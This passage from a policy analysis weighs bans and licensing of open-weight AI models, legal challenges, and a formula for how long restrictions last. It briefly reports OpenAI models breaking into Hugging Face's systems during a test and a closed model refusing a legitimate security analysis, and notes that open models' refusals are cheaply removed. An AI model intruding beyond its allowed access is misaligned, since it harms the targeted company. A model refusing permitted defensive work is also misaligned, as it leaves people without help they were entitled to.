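The capability rule fits the danger better but is harder to enforce. Nobody could test every model on Hugging Face for biological and cyber risks. A regulator would probably test the most capable originals and presume that close derivatives share their results, so it would still need to trace derivatives. The presumption could also restrict a derivative whose makers had removed the dangerous ability, much as GitHub's rule for large fork networks can take down lawful forks. Letting the makers request a separate test would reduce this problem, at least for those who could pay for one.

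Much would also depend on what the test measured. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. DeepSeek's model would therefore fail a test of refusals. But people can cheaply remove an open model's refusals, so an American open model that passed could soon have derivatives that complied with every request.

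A test of ability could produce the opposite result, with K3 passing and the best American closed models failing. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated K3's cyber abilities and found them significantly below those of other frontier models. A law could account for this by setting a stricter limit for open models, because a closed model's developer can block dangerous requests and ban abusive users.

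Foreign developers would not have to cooperate with these tests. The two institutes published their evaluation a week after K3's launch, before Moonshot had released the weights. Publishing results promptly may be harder than testing, though. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

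### Whether an incomplete ban is worth having

MacCarthy makes the fullest case for restricting dangerous open models. He argues that a mandatory safety review has no force unless the government can ban models that fail it. He accepts that some people would still get banned models, but points out that countries ban guns, copyright infringement and other things despite imperfect compliance. In his view, a ban would drive a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

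The gun comparison fits large models better than small ones. Someone has to make and transport each gun, while anyone can easily copy a weights file. But running a model as large as K3 also requires physical hardware, which governments can control more easily than a file. If a model is small enough to run on a laptop, governments could control little besides the download.

People could get banned weights through torrents or a Chinese host, or run them on a foreign company's cloud, so MacCarthy is too optimistic when he writes that they would have to get them from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on American clouds. He does acknowledge that foreign facilities are the main gap in enforcement, and he proposes cooperating with China to close it. Such cooperation seems most plausible for risks that frighten both governments, such as biological weapons.

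Opponents such as the AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, reply that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence of what lawful users could lose. OpenAI models had broken into the company's systems during a test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, which refused because the request contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, this took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data had to leave the company.

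That incident is a strong argument against banning GLM 5.2 because of its developer's nationality, but a weaker one against a rule based on capability, which might still allow the model. American labs could also give verified security teams access to models with fewer restrictions. Openness helps attackers too. Amodei disputed the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought it at least as likely to favour attackers.

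A ban would also raise costs for businesses. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights are public, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A company that lost access to K3 might have to pay much more for a closed model. Banning one named Chinese model would raise costs less because businesses could switch to another, but it would also achieve less.

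Restricting American open models could strengthen foreign suppliers. An essay in Just Security argues that governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford to build their own models will use open ones anyway, and that shutting down American releases would push them towards Chinese models. This is plausible because many users choose open models for their price and the freedom to modify them, and a closed American service may not offer either. The Manhattan Institute suggests giving AI labs legal protection to cooperate against security threats and distillation in return for publishing capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests.

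*Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from Truth on the Market, recommends dropping export controls that do not achieve their aims. It argues that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to stop abuse, since they can see what their customers are doing. Relying on these companies could work well for K3, which most people can use only through one, but not for a small model on a private laptop, which nobody monitors.

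### Whether publishing weights is speech

American developers could challenge a publication ban under the First Amendment. In Universal City Studios v. Corley, the court treated DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, as speech but allowed restrictions on distributing it because of what the code did. Lawyers disagree about whether model weights deserve even that much protection.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer reads DeCSS. The argument is not conclusive, because researchers study weights to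 learn how models work.

An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That standard would be much harder to meet than the one in Corley's case. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these two. It says that a model's answers are not well understood as messages from one human to another, but accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

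Users may have rights of their own. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect Americans' right to receive ideas regardless of their source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wants to download K3 could argue that the government may not keep out a Chinese model because it dislikes the model's answers.

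The reason for a ban could decide whether it survives in court. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes measuring "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" along with security flaws, and criticizes Chinese models for denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. If a model failed partly because of its political answers, its users could argue that the government was suppressing a viewpoint. A rule based only on whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks would be easier to defend.

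Concern about data collection would also give the government little basis for banning American companies from running K3 on their own servers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because the app could give China data about its users. But K3 sends nothing to Moonshot when an American company runs the weights itself.

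A licence requirement raises a separate problem because it stops publication before a court has considered the case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short, fixed period and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and required the court to rule promptly.

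These safeguards suit open weights unusually well because a mistaken release can't be reversed, and a short delay does the developer little harm by comparison. But the deadline would have to leave enough time for a serious safety test, and no court has decided how long that could be.

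## How long a restriction on open weights would last

A licensing system that delayed a model's release by a few months would achieve little if people could get something just as good elsewhere in the meantime. The same is true of a ban on a model that is already public. To compare such measures, we need to estimate their durability, meaning how long each one keeps a given group of users from a capability.

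### The shorter of two times

A restriction stops working for a group once its members can use either a banned copy or a replacement. Its durability for that group is therefore the smaller of two times:

*D* = min(*C*, *S*)

- *C* is the time until the group can get a surviving copy at a cost and risk it will accept.
- *S* is the time until a comparable model becomes available from a source the restriction does not cover.

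Suppose a government bans a model after its developer has published the weights, and a comparable model appears six months later. The six-month figure is invented.

| Group | Share of use | Time to a banned copy, *C* | Time to a comparable model, *S* | Durability, *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of hosted services | 70% | Never | 6 months | 6 months |
| Firms that obey the law | 25% | Never | 6 months | 6 months |
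| Determined users | 5% | 1 day | 6 months | 1 day |

Weighted by use, the ban lasts an average of (0.95 × 6) + (0.05 × 0.03), or about 5.7 months. If the government had stopped the developer from publishing the weights, and nobody had stolen them, all three groups would have waited six months. That would have raised the average by only nine days, but it would have raised the determined users' wait from one day to six months.

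Weighting by use is reasonable for measuring how much ordinary activity a ban disrupts, but misleading if the aim is to prevent harm. If the determined 5 percent accounted for 80 percent of the expected harm, the ban after publication would last only 1.2 months when weighted by harm, compared with six months for the earlier restriction.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a similar formula in a model of release decisions and warns that a restriction can delay defenders more than attackers. In the example, a law-abiding security firm waits six months and a criminal waits a day.

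Commey also allows for several routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a foreign release. If the routes are independent and each has a constant monthly chance of succeeding, the chances add up. A group with three routes that would each take a year on average can expect the fastest to succeed in four months. An estimate based on a single route can therefore make a restriction look much more durable than it is. But the routes may not be independent, since one new export rule could slow several of them.

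### Estimates of the open-closed gap

Nobody has measured *S* directly. The nearest available figure is the time by which open models lag closed ones, which researchers calculate by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since.

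Other groups have applied the same idea to different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates, which include a general index and a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index limited to cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives results on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI compared one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the leading closed models on a range of benchmarks.

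| Test | Gap | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | 93 days (64 at release) | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, Epoch index | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly photographs | 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, combined index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
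| Cybersecurity, short tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |

Much of the variation comes from what each group tested. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out in July. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed in all 41 attempts to develop an attack that could run any chosen code on the target. The most capable closed models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average, so K3 was not yet a substitute for them in developing such attacks.

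Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came much closer soon afterwards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in late September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Epoch's figures are broadly consistent with their finding. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scored 165. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

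The gap looks longer in *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems that find and fix software vulnerabilities. Open-weight models took at most 10 to 14 months to follow the first system that could find and confirm vulnerabilities at a high level. On benchmarks, the survey put the gap at about eight months.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Raschka's three-month gap could be nearly six months. The same analysis also notes that testers often run open models through outside companies whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores, which would overstate the gap.

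A gap in days also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its launch in January 2025, not much further behind than K3. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a small change in the gap can evidently matter a great deal to users.

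Extrapolating the trend is also risky. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

### Matching the gap to the restriction

The open-closed gap is most applicable when a government or company withholds a leading closed model, because it approximates how long everyone else must wait for open weights of the same quality. On the estimates above, the wait would be between two and eight months. It could be longer for an outsider who learns of the model only when it is released, because the developer may have had the same ability in private for some time.

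For a ban on an open model, what matters is how soon another open model that the ban does not cover catches up. Kimi K3 gives two hypothetical cases, both starting when Moonshot published its weights on July 27:

- **A ban on K3 by name.** Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, a better model, 100 days later, so the ban would have lasted at most 100 days.
- **A ban on all Chinese open models.** Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open model, on December 1. Raschka's dates imply that Ergo outscored K3, because a closed model had reached K3's score by April but none reached Ergo's until June. This ban would have lasted at most 127 days.

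If the worked example used 127 days instead of six months, the ban would last about four months, weighted by use. But Ergo did not match K3.1 Pro. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American open models about three months apart. A ban on Chinese models that began in December could therefore last roughly three months if American open models improved as fast as the closed frontier.

For many users, *S* is close to zero whatever the ban covers. A company that only needs good answers can switch to a closed American model the same day and pay more. It would lose access to open weights but keep the capability. An estimate of how long the ban would last should therefore specify whether users are losing open weights or the capability itself.

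### What it costs to run a copy

In the example, determined users find a banned copy within a day, but for a very large model they also need computers that can run it. For K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, priced this set-up and two smaller ones in July. The dollar figures assume about seven yuan to the dollar.

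| Model | Accelerators | Approximate hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 64 Nvidia B200 | 25.6 million yuan ($3.7 million) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 Nvidia H200 | 3.76 million yuan ($540,000) |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 Nvidia H200 | 1.88 million yuan ($270,000) |

The K3 figure covers only the chips and could be too high. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated just over 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, plus 45 kilowatts of power at full load. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) for its hosted version, so the cost of the cheaper set-up would buy about 160 billion tokens. Few people would therefore buy the hardware unless they needed privacy or had lost access to hosted services.

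Commey shows how to include the time needed to arrange hardware in the formula. If a group can look for a copy and arrange the hardware at the same time, *C* is the longer of the two times. If it has to do one after the other, *C* is their sum. Suppose determined users find a copy in a day but need six weeks to rent enough accelerators. The ban then delays them by six weeks, but the average delay for all users rises only from 5.7 to 5.8 months.

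If a foreign company hosted the banned model, this delay would disappear. Hosted use can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' listed prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models that performed similarly.

Home users with a Mac mini could run some of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 and released alongside it. K3 came with no official small versions, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), which calculated that K3's weights would fill the memory of at least 25 Mac minis. Someone who wanted to run K3 privately at home therefore couldn't have done so even before a ban. The delay a restriction causes for home users is the time they wait under it minus the time they would have waited without it.

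Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year. People have to use weaker models until then. In Mozilla's September 2026 figures, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored 23 points below.

### How models age

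A weights file doesn't wear out, but most people stop wanting an old model once a better one costs about the same. A ban on the old model then no longer affects them, even if the ban stays in force for years.

Competition from open models also makes closed ones lose value faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which estimates how quickly AI products depreciate, finds that the gap between the frontier and the best open model roughly halved over the period studied. In the paper's economic model, this doubled the competitive pressure on closed products. A broad ban on open models could therefore help closed products hold their value longer.

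A model's age matters less for some dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be no less dangerous after a better model came out. A six-month ban would therefore only postpone the risk, unless governments used the time to prepare.

An old hacking model, by contrast, becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities while Anthropic kept it from the public. But a fix protects people only after they install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six versions of Firefox from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

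Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time:

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11 percent chance of finishing first. Extending the head start forever would barely raise that chance, because attackers would usually have found a substitute well before the first year ended.

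### Whether chip limits are delaying Chinese models

A government can also make a restriction last longer by delaying the next comparable model. If limits on chips and distillation raised *S* from six months to nine, the ban in the example would last 8.6 months, weighted by use. Determined users would still have a copy after a day, but a restriction imposed before the weights were published would last nine months for them too.

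Reports from November 2026 suggest that Chinese developers were short of computing power. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that Moonshot was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. American law did not then restrict cloud companies' sales of computing power to Chinese firms. In the same week, Oracle reportedly cancelled a $7 billion chip lease with Tencent under American pressure, and DeepSeek reportedly planned to train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and other headlines on that site. By Epoch's figures, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

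A chip shortage could well delay new models, but none of these reports identifies one that came out late because of it. Moonshot's lag instead shrank, from 95 days when K3's weights came out in July to 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November. Chip limits might still have held Moonshot back, since its lag could have been even shorter without them.

American open models make it harder to explain the whole gap by access to chips. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, yet its open model Ergo was 175 days behind at release, much further behind than K3.1 Pro. How much a company spends on an open model, and whether it saves its best work for a closed one, must matter too.

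American policy also changed direction during the year, which makes it harder to compare gaps before and after a rule. Commey notes that in January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy on selling H200-class and weaker chips to approved Chinese buyers. By autumn, American pressure had apparently stopped the Oracle deal. A model released in November may have depended on chips its developer obtained or rented many months earlier, under different rules.

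There is even less evidence about defences against distillation. TechNode reported that ByteDance was restricting its employees' access to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in November, even if they paid for it themselves. That could leave ByteDance with fewer outputs to train on, but it may have had other reasons, such as protecting its own code. According to TechNode, Moonshot improved K3.1 Pro through more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A developer that relies heavily on this method may need less material from competitors' models.

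Release dates can also mislead because developers choose when to publish. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before releasing its weights, and Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety evaluations. An analyst who looked only at release dates could attribute a delay to a chip shortage when it was due to a safety review.

It is therefore plausible that chip limits are delaying Chinese models, but there is no sound basis yet for adding a particular number of months to *S*.

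### The most uncertain inputs

Which input matters most depends on the purpose of the estimate. In the example, raising the gap from three months to eight adds almost five months to the average weighted by use, while raising the determined users' wait from one day to a month adds only a day and a half. But for a policy meant to stop those users, their wait matters most, and there is almost no data on it.

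Researchers could safely measure how hard it is to get and run a withdrawn model by using a harmless one that a popular site no longer offers. They could ask people with different levels of skill to find a copy and get it running, then record how long each person took, what it cost and how many gave up. The results would be more useful than a count of surviving copies, which doesn't show who can find and run them.

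The shares of use are also uncertain. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. But OpenRouter's figures cover only its own traffic, so they leave out companies and individuals who run models themselves. Cloud companies could publish totals for the models they host, and researchers could survey companies that run their own models about whether they would stop after a ban.

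Better estimates of *S* would require tests of the particular ability a government wants to restrict, including private tests that developers can't train for. Commey recommends recording the dates when each model is announced, hosted access starts, the weights are published and a given group can use the model. Also recording when training ended and how many chips were used would help separate the effect of a chip shortage from that of a developer's decision to wait.

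The share of harm that each group would cause is the hardest input to estimate, because serious misuse is rare and often secret. In the example, determined users cause 80 percent of the harm, and a ban after publication lasts a harm-weighted average of 1.2 months. If they caused only 20 percent, it would last 4.8 months. Incident records could narrow that range if investigators noted which model the attacker used, how the attacker got it and whether an easier barrier would have stopped the attack.
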